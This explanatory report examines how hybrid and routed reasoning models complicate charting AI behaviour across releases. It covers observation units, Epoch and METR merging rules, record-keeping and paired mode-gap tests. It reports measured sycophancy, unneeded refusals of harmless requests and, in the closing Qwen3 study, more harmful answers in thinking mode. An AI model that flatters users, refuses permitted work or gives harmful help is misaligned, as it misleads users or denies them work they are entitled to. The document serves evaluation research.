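# Hybrid and routed reasoning models in trend analysis: what counts as one observation and which series it continues

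## How hybrid models and routed systems work, and why they complicate a trend line

Behavioral trend analysis tracks how the behavior of AI language models changes from one release to the next. A release is whatever a developer publishes under one name on one date. An analyst runs the same test on each new model and plots the result against the release date. For example, the analyst might measure unneeded refusal by counting how often each model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Other tests measure honesty or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The method assumes that each release has one value to plot, which was reasonable when a release contained one model that answered in one way.

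Two 2025 releases complicate a trend line. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a hybrid model, meaning it can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a routed system, in which a software component sends each request to one of several models. On a chart of unneeded refusals by release date, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have one point, but Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety document released with the model, reports two figures. Compared with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), unneeded refusals fell by 45% when the model answered directly and by 31% when it reasoned first. If the earlier model's rate is set to 100, the new point could be 55 or 69. Anthropic's public announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), reports only the 45% reduction and does not mention which mode it came from.

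GPT-5 poses a similar problem. On a sycophancy test where lower scores are better, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 0.052 for the fast model and 0.040 for the reasoning model, against 0.145 for the older GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the two models' rates of false answers are 0.47 and 0.40. Neither test has a figure for GPT-5 as a whole. On both tests, both GPT-5 models score lower than the older model in the comparison, so the choice between them changes the size of the improvement but not its direction. On other tests, the choice could change the direction too.

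### What happens when thinking is on

A language model consists of weights, the many numbers that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict words across a very large body of text. Everything after that is post-training, which produces much of the behavior that tests measure. To lower the refusal rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic generated pairs of responses to prompts of varying harmfulness. If either response broke the company's policies, Anthropic marked the less harmful one as better, and otherwise it marked the more helpful one.

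Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that produces reasoning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards good attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. When the attempts include written reasoning, that reasoning improves too. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn this way to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes.

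A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turns on thinking when its system prompt, the text instructions that precede the user's message, contains a maximum number of thinking tokens. The model then writes its reasoning in a separate section before writing the answer, so the answer depends on both the question and the reasoning.

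Anthropic illustrates this with a question about the chance of at least one six in a roll of three dice. In the thinking section, the model decides to find the chance of no sixes and subtract it from 1. It computes (5/6)³ = 125/216 and arrives at 91/216, or about 0.4213. It then writes the reply, which repeats the result with a short explanation. With thinking off, the model would use the same weights but write the reply immediately.

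So when a hybrid model refuses more often in one mode than in the other, different weights cannot be the cause. The cause must lie in what stood in front of the answer, which means the reasoning, together with the system prompt that called for it. This is what makes hybrids attractive to an analyst, since they come close to a controlled comparison. (The word "mode" will mean this from here on: in thinking mode a model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, and in standard mode it answers without a separate reasoning stage.)

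### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and called it the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. The company argued that reasoning should be an ability of a general model rather than a separate model, just as people use one brain for both quick replies and deep reflection. It also said that a single model is easier for users.

Both modes cost the same per token, but users also pay for thinking tokens. Free-tier users had no access to thinking mode. Developers using the API could cap thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000. "Thinking mode" therefore covers a wide range of settings, and a refusal rate measured with a small cap may differ from one measured with a large cap.

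The mode is only one of the choices behind a score. Another is the snapshot, a fixed version of a model. Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during development, each in both modes where possible, and only the last is the released model. Every score comes from a configuration, which is a snapshot together with its mode, effort setting (a control over how much reasoning the model does), system prompt and tools.

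The system around a model can change its score considerably, and this is easiest to see in capability results. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, on the 489 tasks that ran on the company's systems. The score on the same tasks rose to 70.3% when the company sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. The 6.6-point difference is specific to coding and doesn't transfer to honesty or refusal, but on those measures too, one snapshot can get two quite different scores without any change to its weights.

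### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its system card describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, that handles most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. In ChatGPT, a router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on live signals. Once users reach their usage limits, a mini version of each model takes over.

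The API gave developers direct access to the reasoning model, its mini version and a still smaller "nano" version. ChatGPT also had a setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs the reasoning model with extra computation in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests under that setting because it judged the results for gpt-5-thinking to be a good enough stand-in. That may well be right, but it means the safety results for one of the options sold as GPT-5 are assumed rather than measured.

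The name GPT-5 covers five models, one additional setting and the router. On SimpleQA, the mini reasoning model had a false-answer rate of 0.26 and the nano version 0.31, both well below the full reasoning model's 0.40. But the two smaller models also answered fewer questions correctly, 22% and 11% against 55%, and appear to have left many more unanswered. Anyone charting "GPT-5's hallucination rate" could therefore defend a figure as low as 0.26 or as high as 0.47, depending on which version they chose.

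Unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 has a fast model and a reasoning model that were trained separately. The difference between their sycophancy results (0.052 and 0.040) therefore combines the effect of thinking with the effects of every other difference between the two models. It is not a mode gap, which is the difference in a measure between the thinking and standard modes of the same weights.

### Toggle, router and adaptive thinking in late 2026

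Claude 3.7 Sonnet let the user turn thinking on or off. In ChatGPT, a router made that choice for GPT-5. In a newer design, the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long, without a toggle or router. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking, and Google calls it dynamic thinking. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, says the amount of thinking depends on the complexity of each request and no longer on a fixed token budget. One model thus makes the decision that GPT-5's router made by choosing between models. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it planned to merge GPT-5's parts into a single model.

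By November 2026, Anthropic's top models no longer had a simple on/off switch for thinking. The change was gradual, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. Up to and including the Claude 4.5 models, developers could only get thinking by setting a token budget. The 4.6 models accepted either a budget or adaptive thinking, and from 4.7 on the API rejects budgets. Up to and including Claude Opus 4.8, thinking was off unless the developer asked for it, but in the Claude 5 generation it is on by default. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers cannot turn it off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, but they can on Claude Haiku 5.5 if the effort setting is no higher than "high". Claude Sonnet 5.5 has an option that removes the thinking before an answer but keeps short progress notes between tool calls.

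OpenAI's API went through a similar change. GPT-5.6 accepts effort settings from "none" to "max", so it is a hybrid in terms of its controls. The newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject "none", and at any effort level they use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on hard ones. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra still accepts "none" but GPT-6.1 Sol does not, so an analyst cannot infer from the family name alone whether a model has a standard mode. This describes only requests in which a developer names the model, not how ChatGPT assigns ordinary users' requests.

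As of September 2026, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Google's models adjust their thinking by default, and developers can also set a level. A budget of zero turned thinking off in the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that text resembling reasoning might still appear in the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro have no off setting. Several Flash models offer a "minimal" level, which comes close to turning thinking off, but the lowest level for the two latest, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, is "low".

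| Developer | Model | Can a developer turn thinking off? | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | No | High |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Medium |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the thinking before the answer, at high effort or below | High |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below | Medium |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Medium |
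| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Medium |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | No | High |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | Medium |

Standard mode is disappearing, which is the most awkward consequence for trend analysis. An analyst who has tracked Anthropic's Opus models in standard mode since 2025 has no value to add for Opus 5.5, which has no standard mode. The series must either end there or continue with a value measured with thinking on.

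The names of effort settings, which seem to replace the toggle, do not keep a constant meaning across models. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from "low" to "max", as a signal to the model rather than a strict budget. The company recalibrated them for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so "high" there does not produce the same amount of thinking as "high" on Claude Sonnet 5. Default levels also differ between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a test script that leaves the setting blank compares two different levels without any visible sign of it. Google's default likewise changed from high in the preview of Gemini 3 Flash to medium in Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes its levels as relative allowances, so there is no reason to expect equal amounts of thinking from two models at the same level.

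On Anthropic's models, the effort setting affects every token of the response, including tool calls, even when thinking is off. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its programming tool, effort governs how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it carries a task before checking in with the user. At lower effort, the model is more likely to ask for more context. The effort setting may therefore change the results of a study that measures how often a model seeks permission before acting.

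OpenAI uses "standard" in a different sense from the one defined above. Its recent models have a "standard" and a "pro" reasoning mode, which differ in how much work goes into an answer. Developers choose the mode separately from the effort level, so a model in OpenAI's "standard" mode can be thinking at maximum effort.

Adaptive thinking adds another complication because a model may skip thinking on easy prompts and reason at length on others in the same test. The average score then depends partly on how many prompts were hard enough to trigger thinking. In Anthropic's API, a response that involved thinking contains a separate thinking block, even when its text is hidden, so these responses can be counted. The count can also help detect a silent failure. If a developer switches thinking on or off while the model is in the middle of using a tool, the API runs that request without thinking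 and returns no error.

### One observation, and what came before it

A behavioral series lists the values of one behavior measure for successive releases, in date order. Each value is an observation. A lineage is the chain of earlier releases that an analyst treats a new release as continuing. The series and the lineage coincide as long as every release contains one model and replaces the previous release.

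In an invented example, one developer puts out four releases, and a test measures the percentage of cases in which each model agrees with a user's false claim. Release A answers directly. Release B is a separate reasoning model sold alongside A. Release C is a hybrid that replaces both, and release D always reasons before answering.

| Release | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | none |
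| B | none | 20 |
| C | 26 | 22 |
| D | none | 24 |

One analyst follows the model that most users get by default, which is A, then C in standard mode, then D. The values are 30, 26 and 24, so sycophancy is falling in this series. Another analyst compares only models that think, which are B, then C in thinking mode, then D. The values are 20, 22 and 24, so sycophancy is rising. Both analysts used correct measurements and a sensible rule, and both series end on the same value for the same release. An analyst who joins all four releases by date gets a series that changes direction, either 30, 20, 26, 24 with C in standard mode or 30, 20, 22, 24 with C in thinking mode, and could argue that sycophancy is rising or falling.

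These disagreements come from two decisions. The analyst has to decide whether one observation is the release, each mode, each model inside a routed system, or some average over them, and then what came before each observation. A developer's own account can help with the second decision, as when OpenAI named an older model for each part of GPT-5 to succeed, but analysts don't have to follow it. The decisions also constrain each other. If C counts as two observations, it needs two predecessors, and D, which has only one mode, can continue both lines or just one.

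## Deciding what counts as one observation

In the invented example, release C agrees with a user's false claim in 26% of cases in standard mode and 22% in thinking mode. Suppose 80% of its everyday requests run in standard mode and the rest in thinking mode. An analyst who wants a single number for the release could defend 22%, 24%, 25.2% or 26%, depending on what the number should describe.

| Unit | Question it answers | What it hides | Value for release C |
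|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Did training change the model? | How far the result depends on the mode | 24, the average of the two modes |
| Configuration | How does the model behave under these exact conditions? | How common the conditions are | 26 and 22, as two observations |
| Product | How often do users meet the behavior? | Whether the model, the settings or the users changed | 25.2 |
| Best result over all settings | How well can the model do? | Which setting did it, and at what cost | 22 |

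### What each unit describes

Training changes the weights, so a series with one value per set of weights suits an analyst studying how a developer's training affects behavior. But weights produce behavior only when someone runs them in a particular mode with a particular prompt, so the analyst has to average over the modes or pick one to represent the rest. The average for release C, 24, describes neither mode. If the next release scored 30 in standard mode and 18 in thinking mode, its average would also be 24, and a chart of averages would show no change even though the gap between the modes had tripled. This approach is also hard to apply to closed models, because outsiders often can't tell whether two names on a price list share the same weights.

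The configuration is what a test runs, so another analyst can repeat the test and expect the same result apart from random variation. But five effort levels, two system prompts and a choice of tools on or off make 20 configurations of one snapshot. Nobody will test all of them for every release, and 20 values from the same weights are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about a trend. A configuration's score also doesn't show how many people use it.

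The product is the right unit for questions about exposure, such as how often people receive sycophantic answers. Measuring exposure requires real traffic, which usually only the developer has. OpenAI tested gpt-5-main, the fast model in GPT-5, for sycophancy on both a fixed set of messages and live traffic. On the fixed set, its sycophancy score was 64% lower than that of the most recent GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The 64% isn't strictly comparable with the other two figures, because the fixed test produces a score and the live tests count how often the behavior occurs. The two live figures are comparable with each other, and they show a larger improvement for paying users. A product-level figure can therefore change when the mix of users changes, even if the models stay the same.

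Someone who wants to know whether a model can write a working exploit, for example, needs the best result over all settings instead, because the setting that brings out the most ability matters even if few people use it.

An analyst who stores results by configuration can work out the other three units later. The values 26 and 22, together with the usage shares, give the average, an estimate for the product and the best result, but an analyst who stores only 25.2 can't recover 26 and 22. This is a good reason to collect data by configuration even when the final chart will have one point per release.

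### How Epoch merges settings

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by the research organization Epoch AI, has the clearest published rule for turning many settings into one observation. The index combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score per model. It does not measure honesty, sycophancy or refusal, but an index of behavior would also need such a rule.

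Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, as it stood in September 2026, describes an index fitted to 59 benchmarks and 264 models. For each model and benchmark, Epoch takes the highest score over all the settings tested, including different levels of thinking effort and different hosting companies. Its stated aim is to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities. Epoch merges results only when the name and the release day both match, so versions of GPT-4o from different days remain separate. It leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

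The merging happens benchmark by benchmark, before Epoch fits the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects the two:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. Between an ECI of 145 and 150, the expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 48% to 72% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

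If more thinking raises a model's ARC-AGI score from 48% to 72%, that benchmark alone would imply an ECI five points higher. The final ECI moves less because it draws on all of the model's scores. But the model's best ARC-AGI score may come from maximum effort and its best WeirdML score from medium effort, and the index then combines them as if one effort setting had produced both.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry presented a revision of the statistics behind the index on 4 November 2026, as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The new version is Bayesian, meaning that it estimates a range of plausible values for each model's capability and reports the mean of that range with a 90% interval. To enter the index, a model now needs four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas any four scores used to be enough.

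It is still unclear whether the best-score rule survived the revision. *Methodology* does not mention how Epoch AI merges effort settings, but Epoch still published one ECI per model after the revision, so some merging rule must remain. The best-score rule is certain only for the index as it stood in September 2026, and it may not have been the original rule. Aigazine, a news site and a weak source for this, reports that Epoch scored settings such as reasoning modes separately before it switched to using the best result. If so, ECI tables from different periods may use different units under the same column heading.

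### When the name decides

A rule based on names lets the developer's marketing choices partly decide what counts as one observation. On Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one row, at 141.80, although it has two modes. Alibaba released Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-235B on 25 July 2025, and they have separate rows, at 144.77 and 139.03. If Alibaba had sold both under one name, the rule would have merged them and the table would have lost the lower value.

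OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May. In the table, GPT-5.5 scores 158.67 (90% interval 156.41 to 161.45) and GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.56 (141.58 to 146.21), so the intervals don't overlap. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the difference of 15.11 points equals about 13 months of progress. Epoch's trend line passed GPT-5.5 Instant's score in February 2025 and GPT-5.5's in March 2026.

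The choice between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant changes the direction of the series. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores exactly 150 because Epoch uses it to fix the scale. The series then rises by almost 9 points if the next observation is GPT-5.5, but falls by more than 6 if it is GPT-5.5 Instant. An analyst who records only "GPT-5.5" leaves it unclear which of the two was used.

The table does not show whether the two models share weights, so the 15-point gap cannot be attributed to mode. Nor can it be used to estimate any difference in sycophancy or honesty. The name "GPT-5.5" is just as ambiguous when it labels a behavioral result such as a refusal rate.

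A model can also be missing altogether. For 7 August 2025 the table lists GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, but no separate row for gpt-5-main, the model that answered most questions in ChatGPT. This omission matters little for an index of the upper end of capability, but a study of what users experienced would be missing the largest part of that experience.

### Giving each effort setting its own row

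An outside rebuild of the ECI from late August 2026 treats every effort variant as a separate model with its own scores, whereas Epoch treats the variants as one model and keeps the best score. As a result, the rebuild has four values for Claude Fable 5 where Epoch has one.

This approach shows the effect of effort and allows it to be positive or negative. The version of the rebuild that estimates four separate skills still ties the variants to their release, but it doesn't require the high-effort variant to rank above the low-effort one, because a model can overthink. The best-score rule hides such cases. If low effort scores higher on a benchmark, that score enters the model's record, and readers of the index can't see which effort level produced it.

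The rebuild's values differ from Epoch's partly because of the separate rows, but also because the rebuild uses a larger set of benchmarks, drops eight that humans find easy and includes human test-takers. Comparing the two therefore can't isolate the effect of the choice of unit. Measuring that effect would require fitting the same scores twice, once with merged settings and once with separate ones.

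Using separate rows also leaves fewer scores in each row. In the rebuild, test-takers have about six scores each on average, and 94% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark are empty. With so little data, repeated fits of the four-skill version gave different answers. The makers dealt with this partly by assuming that each release in a family is probably better than the one before. This assumption is reasonable for capability, and the data can override it. A study of sycophancy can't make the same assumption, because the study is meant to find out whether newer releases are less sycophantic.

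Behavior studies can avoid gaps in their data more easily than capability indexes can, as long as the analyst runs the tests. A capability index depends on scores other people have published, but an analyst with one sycophancy test can run it at two effort levels on every release.

### The settings behind METR's time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes another widely used capability series. It tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

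METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR arrives at one value per model. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold (the program that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fix failures unrelated to its ability. It then runs the model six times on every task in a larger, separate test set, up to a limit on tokens and time.

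METR also searches for strong performance, but it chooses the setup before it sees the results that count. Under its rule, Epoch selects from the results themselves, so it can pick a lucky run.

METR names several scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, but its general description does not specify a thinking mode or effort setting. Some individual evaluations give more detail. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calls its earlier work on GPT-5 the "GPT-5-Thinking evaluation", so the point for GPT-5 represents the reasoning model and not ChatGPT with its router. The estimate for GPT-5.2 circulates with the label "high". METR lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model, with one value and no mode.

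The scaffold can matter too. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a system called Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. METR reports these time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

From o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon grows by 30% in the Vivaria column and by 110% in the Inspect column, but the intervals for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are wide, at 56 to 247 minutes and 71 to 437 minutes. METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores only for GPT-4o and o3, which did better in Vivaria, and took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On METR's newer set of tasks, o3's results were almost the same in both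 systems, at 116 and 119 minutes. An analyst therefore can't know whether the scaffold matters without testing it.

METR's practice of fitting the scaffold to the model makes sense when measuring capability, because a poor scaffold would make a strong model look weak. It is riskier when measuring behavior, because if one model runs in Claude Code and the next in Codex, a difference in how often they ask permission may come from the instructions built into the two tools. A behavioral series should normally keep the scaffold and prompt the same for every release, and change them only to fix outright failures.

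The cross-release behavior charts in Anthropic's system cards need the same check. A bar labeled with a model's name could represent thinking mode, standard mode or a mixture, and a chart that includes Claude Opus 5.5 cannot show standard mode for every model. The analyst should record a bar's mode only where the card confirms it.

### Why the best result suits capability better than behavior

Even for capability, the best-result rule can produce an average that no single configuration achieved. Suppose a model scores 60% on one benchmark and 40% on another at low effort, and 55% and 70% at high effort. Its average is 50% at low effort and 62.5% at high effort, but the rule keeps 60% and 70%, which average 65%. That figure is acceptable as an upper bound, since a user could in principle choose the right effort level for each type of task, but it is too high as a description of how the model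 performs.

The rule also favors models with more settings. Scores vary from run to run, and the highest of several is likely to have been raised by chance. Suppose that five effort levels are equally good and that their scores vary independently around the true value, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five will be about 2.3 points above the true value on average. With two levels the average excess is about 1.1 points, and with one level it is zero. Older models mostly had one setting, and recent ones often have five or more. A trend built on best results can therefore rise even if the models don't improve, although the effect shrinks when each score averages many runs.

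A deeper problem with measures of behavior is that "best" often has no clear meaning. More correct answers are better on a mathematics test, but a lower refusal rate is better for harmless requests and worse for dangerous ones, and a configuration may refuse few harmless requests precisely because it also refuses few dangerous ones. Picking the best setting for each measure can therefore combine scores that no single configuration achieved. On SimpleQA, for example, the 55% correct answers of GPT-5's full reasoning model and the 26% false answers of its mini version would together suggest a model that answers 81% of the questions and is right about two-thirds of the time when it does, but OpenAI tested no such model. Epoch's rule would not merge these two models, because they have different names, but it would merge two effort settings of one model that showed the same pattern.

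The analyst has to decide whether the series should follow the worst case, the default or the typical case. Suppose that release C's successor agrees with false claims 28% of the time in standard mode and 12% of the time in thinking mode. C defaulted to standard mode, but its successor defaults to thinking mode, and 70% of the successor's requests use thinking.

| Choice | Release C | Successor |
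|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 26 | 28 |
| Default | 26 | 12 |
| Typical case, weighted by use | 25.2 | 16.8 |

The worst case has become slightly worse, while the default and the typical case have improved greatly. The worst case suits a safety assessment, in which somebody may seek out the weakest setting or stumble on it. The default suits questions about people who never change the settings, and an outsider can measure it without usage data. But a developer can change which mode is the default, as happened here. The successor improved by 10 points in thinking mode and got 2 points worse in standard mode, yet the default series falls by 14 points. The typical case comes closest to what users experience, but it depends on usage shares that developers seldom publish, and people may send different requests to each mode.

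The highest misbehavior rate measured across five settings will tend to overstate that setting's true rate, because luck helps determine which setting looks worst. Best results have the same problem. METR's split between development and test tasks also works well here. The analyst can use half of the prompts to find the worst setting and the other half to measure it, so that luck in the choice doesn't affect the result.

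### The minimum record

Whichever unit ends up on the chart, each stored observation needs six entries.

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The full dated identifier, not only the family name |
| Mode | Thinking or standard; for adaptive thinking, also the share of responses that contained thinking |
| Effort | The level or token budget, even when it was the default |
| System prompt | The complete text, or a note that there was none |
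| Tools | The tools available, the scaffold and whether the model could browse the web |
| Run date | The day of the test; for a value from a fitted index, also the date of the table |

Published figures often omit some of these details. Recording "not stated" is better than guessing, because the analyst can later check whether the trend depends on the incomplete observations.

GPT-4o shows why the snapshot and the prompt need separate entries. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because of its sycophantic behavior and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. Users thus met at least three configurations under one name: the earlier version with its old prompt, the withdrawn version, and the earlier version with a new prompt. A sycophancy score labeled "GPT-4o, 2025" could belong to any of them. Capability scores are of little use for detecting this kind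 of change. The three GPT-4o snapshots on Epoch's table, all from 2024, score between 128.80 and 129.36, so treating them as one model would hardly affect a capability trend.

Recorded effort labels can be wrong. According to Aigazine, a bug in Epoch's code attached the wrong effort level to GPT-5's results. After the correction, high and medium effort both scored around 150 on the ECI. The mistake was harmless to the index, but it would have invalidated a study comparing effort levels.

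Tools matter because the same model may have different tools depending on where it is used. ChatGPT browses the web by default, while many API requests do not use browsing, so OpenAI measured factual errors on open-ended questions with browsing on and off. With or without browsing, the reasoning model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, but neither result alone would have shown that the advantage held in both conditions.

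The run date protects against a less obvious error, which is replacing a model's launch value with a later one. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that its comparison values for live models such as o3 come from the latest versions, and may differ slightly from the values published at launch. An analyst who takes o3's value from its own launch document may therefore have a different figure from one who copies it from the GPT-5 card. Neither figure is wrong, but they are separate observations with separate dates. Replacing the older figure with the newer one loses o3's launch value and may change the measured difference between o3 and GPT-5.

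Fitted values also change for other reasons. Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI can shift slightly when new models and results enter the calculation, even if the model's own data are the same. Gemini 3 Pro's ECI is 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI table and 153.06 in the September 2026 table. METR first estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and later listed 173 minutes for the same version of the task suite. Changing the test itself can have a much larger effect. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR adopted a larger set of tasks and the new software. An analyst who took GPT-5 from the old list and its successor from the new one would mistake part of that revision for progress. The test version normally belongs in the description of the whole series, but once it changes, it needs to be recorded for every observation.

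Finally, the record has to separate measurements from assumptions, such as OpenAI's use of the gpt-5-thinking safety results for the untested gpt-5-thinking-pro. If an analyst copies the sycophancy score of 0.040 into both rows, one measurement becomes two identical observations, and the data look more certain than they are. The analyst should enter "not measured" for gpt-5-thinking-pro.

The assumption may also be less accurate for newer models. In Epoch AI's table, the "Pro" version of GPT-5 scores 0.3 points above GPT-5, but the gap is 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. These are capability scores with overlapping intervals, and they don't show that the two versions behave differently. They suggest, though, that a stand-in that was reasonable in August 2025 needs retesting before anyone uses it for a 2026 release.

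## Measuring how much the mode changes behavior

A hybrid release needs one observation or two, depending on the size of its mode gap. An analyst who stores results by configuration can measure the gap by comparing two runs that differ only in mode. The gap can be large for one behavior and close to zero for another, so each behavior in the series needs its own measurement.

### The paired test

The analyst chooses one snapshot, one set of prompts and one grader (the person or program that scores the answers). The model answers every prompt several times in each mode, thinking and standard, with the same tools and, as far as the developer allows, the same system prompt. For each prompt, the analyst subtracts the average standard-mode score from the average thinking-mode score. If the model agrees with a false claim in three of five thinking runs and four of five standard runs, the difference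 for that prompt is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

Write dᵢ for the difference on prompt i and n for the number of prompts. The mode gap is the mean of the differences:

d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Its standard error, which estimates how much d̄ would vary with a different draw of prompts and answers, is:

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives these formulas for comparing two models, and they work equally well for two modes of one model.

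Pairing makes the estimate more precise because subtraction removes the difficulty that a prompt has in both modes. Suppose an analyst runs release C from the invented example once per mode on 400 prompts. It agrees with the false claim on 104 prompts in standard mode and 88 in thinking mode, a gap of −4 percentage points. If it agrees in both modes on 74 of those prompts, it agrees only in standard mode on 30 and only in thinking mode on 14. The standard error is then 1.6 points, and the interval runs from −7.2 to −0.8. Comparing only the two percentages would give a standard error of 3.0 points and an interval from −9.9 to 1.9, which includes zero.

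Sampling several answers per prompt reduces the error from chance variation in individual answers. Miller calculates the reduction for one model's average yes-or-no score when prompt difficulty is evenly spread. Two samples per prompt cut the variance (the squared standard error) by a third and four cut it by half. No number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. The reduction can be larger for the gap between two modes. If the modes behave alike on every prompt, all the variance comes from chance variation in the answers, so four samples cut it by three-quarters. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise, because this can change the behavior itself.

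The n in the formula is the number of prompts, not answers. Five answers to one prompt, or to five paraphrases of it, are not independent, so the calculation has to treat them as one group. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does this. Grouping can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping the questions raised it from 0.44 to 1.34.

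The analyst should also run a null test, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends. This means running one configuration twice and computing the gap between the runs. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired test of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open hybrid models, at sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Each model answered 1,636 harmful requests from two public test sets, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, once in each mode. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer gave real help with the request.

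| Model size | Unsafe answers, standard (%) | Unsafe answers, thinking (%) | Paired gap in answers (95% interval) | Paired gap when reasoning also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) | +10.0 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) | +13.4 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) | +6.5 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) | +5.2 |

The paired gaps in answers include only requests that the model answered in both modes, so they differ slightly from what you get by subtracting one rate from the other. The last column counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer contains harmful help. That makes sense for open models, whose users can read the reasoning, but it means a response in thinking mode can fail on its reasoning or its answer, while one in standard mode can fail only on its answer.

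Thinking made the answers less safe at all four sizes, but the evidence for the 8B model is weak. The interval for the difference barely excludes zero, and an exact test on the requests where the modes disagreed gives a p-value of 0.0535, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Latif and colleagues also ran one version of another open model, OLMo 3, twice at the same settings, which is close to a null test. The unsafe rates were 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. A gap of 1.7 points is not far above the differences between these repeated runs.

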